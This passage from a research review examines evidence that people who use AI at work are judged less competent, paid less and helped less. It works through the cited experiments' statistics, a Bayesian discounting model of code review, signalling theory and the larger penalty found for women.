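Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four pre-registered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, 497 participants imagined using either a generative AI tool or a traditional dashboard for a task at work, then predicted how managers and coworkers would see them. Those who imagined using AI expected to seem lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent, according to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. Both groups imagined using software, so the worry was about AI in particular rather than tools in general.

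In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

The comparison with human help is useful because the company experiment didn't include one. An engineer who asks a colleague for help has also done less of the work alone. If people thought less of anyone who needed help, the AI users and the employees with human help would have received similar ratings. But participants may have imagined that the AI gave more help than a coworker would, for example by doing most of the job instead of offering a few suggestions.

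In the third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well their choice performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. Unless the two kinds of candidate performed equally well, one of these groups probably earned less because of its preference.

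Real recruiters may be harsher. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, cite research in which recruiters rated applicants they strongly suspected of using AI 40.6% lower than applicants they did not suspect, even after the researchers accounted for actual AI use. But recruiters may be quicker to suspect AI in an application they already dislike, so part of that gap may not be a penalty for AI.

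The fourth experiment tested whether the type of task mattered by asking 1,006 participants to judge candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI themselves were more likely to see the AI users as lazy and rated them as a worse fit for the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited. This reversal was in ratings of fit, so some participants may still have thought the AI users were lazy but expected them to do the job well.

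It's less clear whether programming counts as a task that suits AI in this sense. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast page from the researchers' own school, Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, lists coding among the tasks where AI users risk less damage to their reputation. But the digital task Dolan describes was writing emails. Better evidence comes from the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. People thought that someone who used AI for personal messages was lazier and less caring, even if they finished the message themselves and were honest about using AI. People were far less critical of using AI to write code or organise schedules.

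Yet the company's engineers did penalise an author for using AI to write code. Outsiders may see code as a technical chore that a machine might as well do, while engineers see it as the skill they are paid for. The studies also measured different things. The Kent researchers asked about laziness and care, and an engineer could think using AI isn't lazy but still doubt that the author could have written the code alone.

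At the company, AI use lowered ratings of the person but barely changed ratings of the work, a pattern with a close parallel in creative work. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire describes three experiments and a field survey on people who created something with either AI or another person. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but people judged the creators who had worked with AI more negatively and thought they had put in less effort.

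### Lower pay

People also pay AI users less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found this consistently across 13 studies with 4,956 participants. Participants paid AI users less across different tasks, kinds of worker and forms of payment, regardless of what they thought of the quality of the work. A 2025 version of the paper, *The AI Penalization Effect*, reported the same pattern in 11 studies with 3,846 participants. The 2026 version extends that work, so the two are not independent evidence.

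Some of the studies used imaginary workers, but in others participants set the real pay of gig workers, who do short paid jobs. The results with real pay are more convincing because real people lost money. However, this situation is very different from a manager setting the pay of an engineer on the team, because the manager may have to replace an engineer who is underpaid, whereas someone who underpays a gig worker may never deal with that worker again.

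Kim and colleagues explain the pay cut by what people infer about the worker's effort and agency. Agency here means how far the worker was "the originating source of the core intellectual or creative contribution". An engineer who designs a payment system, decides how it should handle failures and has AI write the individual functions has saved effort but kept most of the agency. An engineer who spends all night prompting an AI until it produces a design the engineer doesn't understand has worked hard but has little agency.

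Workers who kept creative agency over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. This suggests that people will forgive a worker for saving time with AI if the main ideas are still the worker's own. But people may also have assumed that these workers tried harder, so perceived effort could explain part of the result.

When a worker uses AI, a manager often can't tell whether the main ideas came from the worker or the tool. *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, an article in The Next Web, quotes Riedl, one of the paper's four authors, who says that when workers disclose AI use without details, managers seem to assume "it was used in a way that reduces agency". The company's engineers apparently made a similar assumption, given how little of the work they credited to the AI-assisted author. The article also describes Deepak, an IT developer in India who began openly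 crediting the coding agents he used. His managers came to assume that the AI had done all his good work, and he thinks this stalled a promotion. He can't know whether he would have been promoted otherwise, but his account shows how losing credit could affect an engineer's pay without anyone deciding to cut it.

In the experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model on a task that took real effort. Some did. They could not have been trying to save money, whereas an employer might use a worker's AI use as an excuse to pay less.

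### Less help from colleagues

Wu and Jiao studied whether people are less willing to help a colleague who works with AI. They first surveyed 375 employees at firms in Hubei, Jiangsu and other parts of China, in industries including finance, IT services and education. Each respondent rated how much one particular coworker worked with AI. In a second questionnaire, respondents reported how much they had helped that coworker and whether they thought the coworker used AI out of laziness or to avoid responsibility.

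The more a coworker seemed to work with AI, the less help respondents reported giving them (r = −0.53). That is a strong correlation, but it could have several causes. Respondents who disliked a coworker may have helped less and also exaggerated how much that person relied on AI. Wu and Jiao adjusted for the quality of the relationship, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. People may also turn to AI because they get little help from colleagues.

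AI users may get less help simply because they ask for less. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using language models for work tasks reduced people's intentions to seek help from colleagues. If a developer asks an AI about an error message instead of asking a colleague, the colleague gives less help without penalising the developer. The same paper cites earlier research in which frequent AI use was associated with both loneliness and giving more help to colleagues.

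Wu and Jiao's second study was an experiment, which avoids most of these problems. They asked 320 employees to imagine a coworker called Zhang San, who either worked with AI constantly or used it only for minor jobs such as looking up information. Participants were less willing to help the heavy user, by 0.98 points on a five-point scale. The published margin of error implies a Cohen's d of about 0.9, nearly three times the competence penalty at the company. However, participants only reported what they would do and didn't have to spend any time helping.

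Participants also thought the heavy user was lazier and more likely to be avoiding responsibility. Someone who suspects a colleague of avoiding responsibility may worry about sharing the blame if the work goes wrong. The experiment doesn't clearly show whether this worry or the impression of laziness reduced help more. Wu and Jiao conclude that the worry did, but their estimates are 0.23 points for the worry and 0.19 for laziness, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Together, the two suspicions account for about 42% of the drop in willingness to help.

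The experiment also varied how closely Zhang San's work and the AI's depended on each other. In one version, the steps were separate and Zhang San decided on the final product. In the other, the AI's analysis shaped his choices and his input shaped what the AI did next. Heavy AI use raised suspicions that he was avoiding responsibility by 0.45 points in the first version and 1.28 in the second, presumably because it was harder to tell which decisions were his.

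Wu and Jiao report a similar pattern for laziness, where the effect grew from 1.01 to 1.49 points, but their test of that difference looks wrong. They report a t value (the difference divided by its standard error) of 2.89, and a t value has to be around 2 or more to count as significant. Each effect has a standard error of about 0.18, so the difference should have a standard error of 0.18 × √2, or about 0.26, which gives a t of 1.9. The same calculation reproduces their published result for avoiding responsibility. So there is good evidence that intertwined work makes people suspect a colleague of avoiding responsibility, and weaker evidence that it makes the colleague look lazier.

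### Physicians judging other physicians

Most of the participants so far were judging work outside their own profession. An experiment with clinicians is closer to code review because they were judging a peer. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), 276 practising clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rated that physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no generative AI, 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making decisions, and 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions. The penalty was therefore a little over half smaller when the physician used AI for verification.

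These penalties are large. The drop of 2.14 points for using AI as the main tool is more than a third of the scale's range, compared with about 6% at the company. But the physician in this condition had handed over much of the judgement that a physician is paid for, while the company's reviewers read only that AI had assisted. The clinicians also judged a description of a person, whereas the engineers had the code in front of them.

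The clinicians did see some value in the technology, rating its usefulness for accuracy at 4.30. Patients may react similarly to how physicians' peers do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effects were stronger among younger participants.

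### How the studies compare

| Study | Who judged | Outcome | Stakes | Difference for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company experiment | 1,026 engineers | Competence | Fictional author | 0.62 points lower on an 11-point scale (d = 0.31) |
| Reif and colleagues, second experiment | 1,215 people online | Laziness, competence, diligence | Fictional employee | Worse than with other help or none |
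| Reif and colleagues, third experiment | 1,718 people acting as managers | Hiring | Managers' own pay | Chosen less by managers who didn't use AI, more by frequent users |
| Kim and colleagues | 4,956 people in 13 studies | Pay | Hypothetical pay in some studies, real pay in others | Consistently lower pay |
| Wu and Jiao, survey | 375 employees | Reported help | Real coworkers | Less help (r = −0.53) |
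| Wu and Jiao, experiment | 320 employees | Willingness to help | Fictional coworker | 0.98 points lower on a 5-point scale (d about 0.9) |
| Yang and colleagues | 276 clinicians | Clinical skill | Fictional physician | 2.14 points lower on a 7-point scale, or 0.94 if AI only verified |

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how much AI use each study described. Wu and Jiao compared constant use with occasional use, and the largest drop among physicians was for letting AI lead. Neither result shows that coworkers or physicians judge the same amount of AI use more harshly than engineers do.

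### What to expect among engineers

At the company, engineers' ability to read each other's code didn't protect the author's reputation for competence, though it should help protect good engineers from unfair judgements. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a similar result when the evidence of quality was past accuracy instead of code. Workers ranked 20 real profiles that showed each person's accuracy and AI use in an earlier job, and earned more if they correctly predicted who would do well in the next one. They ranked people lower for relying on AI, even though they could see how accurate each person had been. These workers had previously had their own AI use judged.

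Code is even weaker protection against seeming lazy, because a reviewer can see whether forty lines work but not how long they took to write. However, close colleagues know more about each other than the participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments knew about the people they rated. Reif told PsyPost that the experiments captured first impressions of strangers and can't show what happens when someone long known for hard work starts using AI.

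Impressions of laziness should weaken as AI use spreads. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once the tools are standard, people can infer less about a colleague from whether they use them, and that people also respond to what their colleagues produce with AI. This fits the result at Microsoft, where Butler and colleagues detected no competence penalty.

The pay result is harder to apply to engineers. Most earn a salary, and a manager can't normally cut it because AI made one feature quicker to build. Kim and colleagues found that contracts which rule out such cuts reduce the penalty. Managers have more freedom over bonuses and promotions, which often depend on who gets onto good projects and who gets credit for them. According to *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, the software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague disclosed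 using AI, even when the work was equally good.

Colleagues' reluctance to help may carry over better to engineering, because engineers depend on each other's time. A reviewer who approves a pull request may share the blame if the code fails, so they have reason to care whether the author will take responsibility for it. Butler and colleagues point out that the notes in their experiment named the engineer as the author and AI as a tool, which left the engineer accountable. It is easy to see the engineer as accountable when AI has finished a few lines. When an agent has written the whole pull request and the author has steered it through several rounds, the work looks much more like the intertwined version of Zhang San's job, where suspicions of avoiding responsibility were strongest.

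## Why reviewers give less credit: bias or reasonable inference?

Acar and colleagues reported that engineers at the company marked AI users down "despite reviewing identical work". The wording suggests that the reviewers were being unfair. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The code was the same whether or not AI had supposedly helped.
2. Reviewers should judge an engineer's competence by the work alone.
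3. So the author should have received the same competence rating either way.
4. Reviewers gave the AI-assisted author a lower rating, so they were biased.

The experiment guarantees premise 1, and the lower rating is well established. The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

Premise 2 is right for some decisions. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a pull request mainly needs to know whether the code works and whether others can maintain it. But competence is a quality of the engineer, and the code is only evidence of it. Suppose two engineers submit the same sorting function, and one copied it from a textbook. Both functions are good enough to accept, but a manager who needs someone to invent a new algorithm has learned much more about the engineer who didn't copy.

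Premise 2 would also rule out judgements that seem fairly sensible. At Microsoft, Butler and colleagues found that reviewers thought the author of identical code was more competent when a label gave the author a very senior job title. They call this a bias, but companies presumably promote people partly for their skill, so a title is some evidence of competence beyond the code itself. The title also raised ratings of the code by almost as much (0.15 on a standardised scale, against 0.18 for the author), which is harder to defend because reviewers could read the code for themselves. In the company experiment, the AI label clearly changed only the author's rating.

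### The discounting principle

The reviewers may have been doing what Harold Kelley's discounting principle describes in the psychology of how people explain events and behaviour. Under this principle, a cause is "discounted if other plausible causes are also present" (Kelley, quoted in DiVitto and McArthur, 1978), so people give it less credit for a result when they know of something else that could have produced it.

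AI help makes good code weaker evidence of the author's ability. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives a similar example, in which someone who has bought an automatic sprinkler finds the grass wet in the morning. The sprinkler seems to have worked, but the owner becomes less sure after reading that it rained overnight. The rain didn't affect the sprinkler, but it made wet grass weaker evidence that the sprinkler had come on.

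This reasoning can justify withholding extra credit for good code, but not lowering the reviewer's original opinion of the engineer. Suppose the owner thought the sprinkler had a 70% chance of working, and the wet grass raised that to 95%. If the owner then learns that rain would have soaked the lawn anyway, the estimate should return to 70%. It should fall below that only if rain makes sprinklers fail. Similarly, if code is good even by the standards of AI-assisted work, reviewers shouldn't rate its author below an engineer whose code they haven't seen. The company experiment had no group that rated an engineer without seeing code, so it can't show whether the AI user's average of 6.18 fell below that baseline. If it did, reviewers were treating AI use as a bad sign in itself.

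Khemlani and Oppenheimer also describe earlier work by Morris and Larrick on how much discounting is justified. The justified amount depends on how likely each cause was beforehand, how reliably it produces the result, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. A reviewer should therefore discount heavily if AI could easily have written the whole snippet, and even more if weaker engineers are more likely to use AI.

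Researchers disagree about whether people discount by the right amount. The psychologist McClure argued that many experiments created discounting artificially by using a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so that giving more credit to one meant giving less to the other. The company's competence ratings don't have this problem, because a reviewer could give the author top marks and still believe that AI had helped. The question about how much the author contributed is more vulnerable to it.

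*Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1977) proposed that people look for causes until they have enough to explain a result, then ignore or dismiss the rest. A reviewer who reasoned this way would decide that AI wrote the code and never ask who chose the approach or caught the tool's mistakes. The study's participants discounted other causes less when they were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with what they were doing, so carelessness may explain some of the discounting.

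People can also judge a person for the AI use itself. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), readers felt they learned less about the sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted, which is what discounting predicts. But when the researchers asked 139 participants why the sender, John, had used AI, most of the reasons they gave were unflattering. Of the 145 reasons, 84 concerned his competence, such as laziness or needing help with wording. Another 52 concerned his situation, such as a sensitive topic or lack of time, and only 9 concerned poor character or coldness. An engineer's reviewers could likewise discount the code and take the AI use as a sign of weakness.

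### A worked example

A simple model illustrates how an unprejudiced reviewer could produce a competence penalty. The numbers are made up, except for the AI's share of the work, which roughly matches what the company's reviewers believed.

Suppose engineers' ability, *a*, follows a bell curve with an average of 6 and a variance of 1. The quality of an engineer's code also depends on luck and on how easy the task was, which the model treats as noise, *e*, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without AI, quality is

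*q = a + e*

With AI, the tool does a share *w* of the work, and its part has quality *m*:

*q = (1 − w)a + wm + e*

The reviewer sees code of quality 8 and wants to estimate the author's ability. The best method is to compare the code with what the reviewer expected and credit the author with part of the difference.

Without AI, the reviewer expected a 6, so the code is 2 points better than expected. Ability and noise have equal variance, so the reviewer attributes half of those 2 points to the author's ability and estimates it at 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.0.

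Now suppose AI did 60% of the work (*w* = 0.6) at a quality of 7. The reviewer would expect 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6, so the code is only 1.4 points better than expected. The author also gets a smaller part of the credit, 0.4 / (0.4² + 1) = 0.345. The estimate is 6 + 0.345 × 1.4 = 6.48.

The estimate therefore falls by 0.52 points, even though the reviewer has nothing against AI or the people who use it. The company experiment found a similar drop of 0.62, but the similarity is a coincidence, because different variances would give a different drop.

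The size of the drop depends heavily on how much of the work the reviewer thinks AI did:

| AI's share of the work (*w*) | Estimated ability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | – |
| 0.10 | 6.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 6.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 6.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 6.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 6.11 | 0.89 |

The company's reviewers credited the AI-assisted author with only 35 to 40% of the work, so they attributed 60 to 65% to the AI. That was a guess, and probably a high one, since most adopters at this company used the assistant only lightly. If AI had done a tenth of the work, the justified drop in this example would be 0.06 points, not 0.52. A reviewer who reasons correctly from a bad guess can still treat the author unfairly. Reviewers who had used the assistant imposed no penalty, perhaps because they guessed a lower share for the AI.

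The model also gives a way to tell discounting from prejudice. A reviewer who gives AI some of the credit for good code should also give it some of the blame for bad code. In this example, when quality is below about 4.7, the reviewer should rate an engineer's ability higher if they used AI. If AI users are as able as other engineers on average, discounting reduces both the praise and the blame they get, and their average rating stays the same. Prejudice would lower their ratings whatever the quality. The company experiment used only one snippet, which reviewers rated at about 7, so it can't distinguish the two explanations, but repeating it with bad code could.

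### Less credit for women

The company's reviewers credited men with 40% of the AI-assisted work and women with 35%, according to Çıtak. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Reviewers saw the same code and the same statement about AI whether the engineer was a man or a woman, so they must have assumed that the women had relied on the tool more.

This assumption can't explain much of the gender difference in the competence penalty. Raising the AI's share from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the estimate in the example by about 0.06 points, whereas the penalty in the experiment was 0.42 points larger for women than for men. Çıtak also reports that the gender difference in competence ratings remained after the researchers controlled for credited contribution. This result is consistent with the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers may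 have credited the author with less of the work because they already thought less of her.

A lower opinion of women's ability would have a bigger effect. Suppose a reviewer expects male engineers to average 6 and female engineers 5.5. For the same code of quality 8, written without AI, the reviewer would estimate the man's ability at 7.0 and the woman's at 6.75. If AI did 60% of the work, the estimates would be 6.48 and 6.05, so the gap would grow from 0.25 to 0.43 points. The gap grows because the reviewer learns less from the code and relies more on prior beliefs. Reasonable discounting can therefore make a stereotype more damaging. Those prior beliefs are assumptions in the model, so its results can't justify them.

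### Code as a signal of ability

In economics, a signal lets people show a quality that others can't see directly. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models written job applications as signals of ability. In the model, employers can learn about ability from a good application because able workers need less effort to write one than weaker workers do. If AI makes good applications easy for everyone to write, employers learn less from them.

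Employers do seem to adjust how they judge applicants when AI tools become available. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on the freelance job site Freelancer.com. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that were better tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs. The drop in correlation was larger among experienced employers, which suggests that they understood better what a letter was worth and weren't just prejudiced against an unfamiliar technology.

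Shiwei Ye found signs of a similar change for code. In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (2025), Ye models a developer who divides time between coding, where AI helps, and more creative work such as starting new projects, where it doesn't. In the model, AI makes coding more productive but makes the code a noisier signal of talent. Future employers weigh each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise.

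For example, suppose an employer has three equally precise sources of information about a junior developer: the developer's code, their creative work and what the employer already believed. Each gets a weight of one third. If AI doubles the variance of the noise in the code, the precision of the code as a signal falls from 1 to 0.5. The weight on code falls to 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%, and the weight on creative work rises to 40%. The change matters less for a senior developer with a long track record, because employers were already learning little from their latest code. Ye's model therefore predicts that AI will lead senior developers to code more and juniors to put more effort into creative work.

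To test this, Ye examined open-source work by developers at American public companies before and after GitHub Copilot's general release in June 2022. Ye compared developers who mostly used programming languages where AI is especially helpful, such as Python, with those who used other languages. Among the developers most exposed to AI, seniors' coding activity grew about 9.2% more than juniors'. Juniors led more original projects than seniors, and all-junior teams with high exposure created projects worth 14% more, judging by the stock market's reaction.

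Junior developers with high AI exposure were also 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers each quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative developers tended to get more senior jobs, while those who had mainly written code tended to get more junior ones. AI exposure had no such effect on moves within a company, which Ye attributes to current employers already knowing how good their developers are.

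These results support the idea that AI has made code weaker evidence of ability, at least to outsiders. But they are indirect, because Ye had data on what developers did and where they went but not on what anyone thought of their code. The study also relied on ChatGPT to score how useful AI was for each programming language. If current employers do know their developers well, discounting should matter less for an internal promotion than the company experiment might suggest.

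### What AI use reveals about the user

Reviewers might also think less of AI users because they believe weaker engineers are more likely to use AI. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on which engineers use AI, and economic models differ on this.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The most able workers buy none and may work harder than before to stay ahead, while less able workers buy part of what they submit. If AI is cheap enough, the least able buy all of it. In a workplace like that, a reviewer who learned that an engineer had used AI would have good reason to lower their estimate of the engineer's ability.

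In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) finds that either the more able or the less able workers may be the ones using AI. When the work still reveals who is more able, the more able workers pay for AI because it saves them effort and the others don't try to match them. When everyone submits work of the same quality, the less able workers use AI and the more able ones work by hand. More able workers in this model also need less effort to edit AI output, whereas in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's main model everyone is equally good at using AI.

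Both models assume that employers can't see who used AI. Vaccari notes that if they could, the way a worker produced the work would become a further signal. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) considers that situation among academic economists, where readers draw conclusions from both the presence and the absence of a note about AI. A note on a single-author paper identifies the AI user, but on a four-author paper each author is only 25% likely to be the one who ran the tool. This paper's model therefore predicts that papers disclosing AI use will have more authors on average. But in the data, single-author papers disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams of any size, so concern for reputation evidently isn't the only thing that decides who discloses.

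The company's usage records can't show whether adopters were better or worse engineers than their colleagues, so a reviewer who assumed they were worse was guessing.

### Skilled AI use as a competence

In the worked example, the AI's part of the code was equally good whoever used it. In practice, some engineers are better at explaining a task to the tool, noticing when its answer is wrong and deciding when to ignore it, so good AI-assisted code is evidence of skill with AI as well as coding ability.

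Suppose this skill varies as much as ability does and is unrelated to it, so that the AI's part has an average quality of 7 but is better or worse depending on the user. Two engineers have again submitted code of quality 8, one without AI and one who had AI do 60% of the work. A manager wants to know how good their next piece of code will be:

| Next task | Engineer who worked alone | Engineer who used AI |
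|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.00 | 6.37 |
| With AI doing 60% of the work | 7.00 | 7.08 |

If the next task has to be done without AI, the manager should clearly prefer the engineer who worked without it. If AI will be available, the engineer who used it is a slightly better choice, because they have already shown some skill with the tool.

Yet people may penalise AI use even when the next task also involves AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers evaluated profiles by predicting accuracy on the same AI-assisted image-categorisation task, with money at stake. They raised a profile's score by about 1 point for each percentage point of past accuracy, but lowered it by 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI. AI reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of them.

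Concern about how workers would perform without AI can't explain why evaluators penalised those who relied on it, because the workers would have AI again. Relying on it was also sensible, since the AI was right 85% of the time and no worker was that accurate alone. The penalty might have been justified if heavier users went on to do worse than their past accuracy suggested. Otherwise, the evaluators were penalising reliance on AI for its own sake, which is better evidence of bias than anything in the company experiment.

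Even a reviewer who values skill with AI needs evidence of it. Shakiba (2026), in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, describes an engineering course at the University of Sydney where students may have AI write much of their code but must make the important decisions themselves. Knowing that AI contributed doesn't show whether a student understood the work, checked it or could defend it, so the course also assesses how students test their code and explain their choices. The company's reviewers saw only a finished snippet and a statement that AI had helped, so they couldn't tell whether the author had directed the tool well or accepted its first answer.

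## Is the penalty larger for women and older engineers?

Gai, Hou and Tu predicted a larger penalty for women and older engineers, but their experiment tested only the prediction about women. The penalty was about twice as large for women as for men, but that difference is far less certain than the penalty itself.

### The drop for women and for men

When reviewers believed AI had helped, they rated a woman's competence 0.83 points lower and a man's 0.41 points lower, according to Çıtak. In standard deviations, the drops were 0.42 and 0.21. Across the versions with and without AI, women averaged 6.21 and men 6.77. If the groups were equal in size, these figures imply the following averages:

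| Author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 (6%) |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 (13%) |
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Reviewers rated women 0.35 points lower than men even for code supposedly written without AI. As a result, a woman who worked without AI got about the same rating as a man who used it. When both had supposedly used AI, the gap more than doubled.

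The author's gender affected ratings almost as much as AI did (0.28 standard deviations against 0.31). Butler and colleagues cite an earlier brain-imaging study in which software engineers acknowledged a bias against machine-written code about three times as strong as their gender bias. Engineers may be more willing to admit distrusting machines than distrusting women.

AI use lowered men's ratings too. Their drop of 0.41 points would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, yet Gai told HR Reporter that a male engineer who uses AI "doesn't get penalized for that". The 9% drop is the average penalty for men and women together, but Stanford Social Innovation Review presented it as the gap between female and male engineers. The experiment measured how far ratings fell, not how many people lost standing, so it doesn't support Lean In's claim that women were twice as likely as men to lose standing.

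### Could the difference be chance?

Reviewers who treat men and women alike could still produce drops of 0.83 and 0.41 if the reviewers who saw a woman using AI happened to be harsh ones. An interaction test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. Çıtak reports tests of the overall AI penalty and the overall gender gap, but no interaction test. The approximate test below is calculated from rounded published figures and is not a result from the working paper.

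- The test of the overall penalty gave F = 25.51. The square root of F is the t value, 5.05.
- The overall penalty was 0.62 points, so its standard error is 0.62 / 5.05 = 0.123.
- The standard error of the difference between the two drops is twice that, or 0.246.
- The difference is 0.42 points, which gives t = 0.42 / 0.246 = 1.71 and a p-value of about .09.

If reviewers penalised men and women equally, about 9% of experiments like this would still produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The 95% range for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.90 points. The estimate that women face "twice the penalty" is even less precise, because the data are consistent with anything from a slightly smaller penalty for women than for men to one twelve times as large.

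Gai, Hou and Tu predicted that women would lose more, so one could argue for counting only differences in that direction, which would halve the p-value to about .04. That is reasonable if their registered plan specified it, but a result that depends on this choice is fragile either way.

The main problem is that the experiment was too small for this question. If the penalty for using AI really is 0.42 points larger for women than for men, an experiment with 1,026 people would produce a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 2,750 people. The p-value of .09 is therefore no reason to think that reviewers treat men and women alike, and the best single estimate is still that the penalty is twice as large for women.

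### What the "26%" refers to

Press accounts also quote a figure of 26% but disagree about what it means. LeadDev reports that men who had never used the tool rated women 26% less competent for using AI. Tech Monitor reports that women who used AI were judged 26% more harshly than men who used it.

LeadDev's version fits the published data. Male non-adopters rated women 1.79 points lower when AI had supposedly helped, a 26% drop from about 6.9. Tech Monitor's version doesn't fit the figures for reviewers as a whole. They rated women who used AI 12% lower than men who used it, and the women's penalty was about twice as large as the men's.

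A drop of 1.79 points is 0.89 standard deviations, more than double the average drop for women, but it comes from a small part of the sample. The published averages suggest that about two-thirds of the reviewers were non-adopters. If that was true of both men and women, only about 85 male non-adopters rated a woman who used AI, and another 85 rated a woman who didn't. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.6 points. Dividing reviewers by gender and AI use also gives researchers several results to choose from, and the most extreme one is usually partly due to chance.

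On the same assumption, male non-adopters were about a third of the reviewers, yet they account for about 0.6 of the 0.83 points that women lost. They probably marked men down less. If they had marked men down by 1.79 points, as they did women, that alone would have lowered men's average by 0.6 points. The other reviewers would then have had to rate men higher for using AI to bring the drop back to 0.41. That could happen by chance, but it would be odd.

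### Status characteristics theory

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologists Berger, Cohen and Zelditch set out in 1972, offers one explanation of why the penalty for using AI might be larger for women. It holds that people judging someone's performance at a task rely on attributes that society values, such as a high rank in an organisation. Butler and colleagues point out that people do this even when the attribute carries no information about the task. Gender can work in the same way. In a field where people associate skill with men, they expect less of a woman before they have seen her work.

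A reviewer who expects less of female engineers may be surprised by good code from a woman and explain it by crediting AI. The same code from a man would be roughly what the reviewer expected, so the reviewer would have less reason to credit the tool.

The worked example of the unprejudiced reviewer, who relies more on prior beliefs when AI has helped, shows how large this effect could be. The reviewer would have to expect women to be 0.70 points less able than men to produce the 0.35-point gap in ratings of work done without AI. If AI did 60% of the work, the same belief would produce a gap of 0.60 points. The experiment found a gap of 0.77 points, with a margin of error of 0.34.

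A stereotype about women's ability, combined with ordinary discounting, could therefore explain most or all of the extra penalty, even if reviewers had no special objection to women using AI. The penalty would still be unfair to women, because the code was identical. If a company persuaded its reviewers to ignore AI use, the gap would shrink only to 0.35 points, its size without AI.

### Bias in code review before AI assistants

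If status shapes code review, signs of it should predate AI assistants. Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, matched more than 1.4 million GitHub users to the gender on their public Google+ profiles and examined pull requests made up to April 2015. Project owners accepted 78.7% of women's requests and 74.6% of men's. The researchers had expected owners to reject more of the women's requests.

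The median request from women added 29 lines, against 20 for men, so smaller changes don't explain women's higher acceptance rate. Their rate was higher in almost every programming language, and among both project insiders and outsiders. Self-selection may explain this, because women who persist in a field with so few women may be better programmers than the average man in it.

According to Butler and colleagues' summary, women's requests were accepted more often than men's when others could not tell the author's gender, and less often when they could. This suggests bias, but developers decide how much their profiles reveal, so the women whose gender was visible may have differed in other ways from those whose gender was hidden.

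*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analyzes more than two million code reviews between colleagues at Google. It measures pushback, which *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines as perceived "unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. Women faced more pushback than men, older engineers more than younger ones, and non-White engineers more than White ones, even after the researchers accounted for seniority and time at the company. They estimated that the excess pushback took up over 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google. But engineers submit different code, and records like these can't fully separate the effect of reviewer bias from that of more contentious changes.

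Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre could separate the two, and their results fit poorly with the status explanation. They took a sample of code from the practice-interview platform, where women had received lower ratings than men, and gave it to computer science students who never met the programmers. Some students saw the programmer's first name and others saw only initials. The gender gap disappeared in both groups, so even students who knew they were reading a woman's code rated it no lower than a man's.

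The gap on the platform therefore seems to have come from talking over video. It widened by 4% of a standard deviation for every extra fifteen minutes of conversation. Showing interviewers automated test results raised everyone's ratings but didn't narrow the gap. If the gap had come only from a belief that women write worse code, the test results should have narrowed it.

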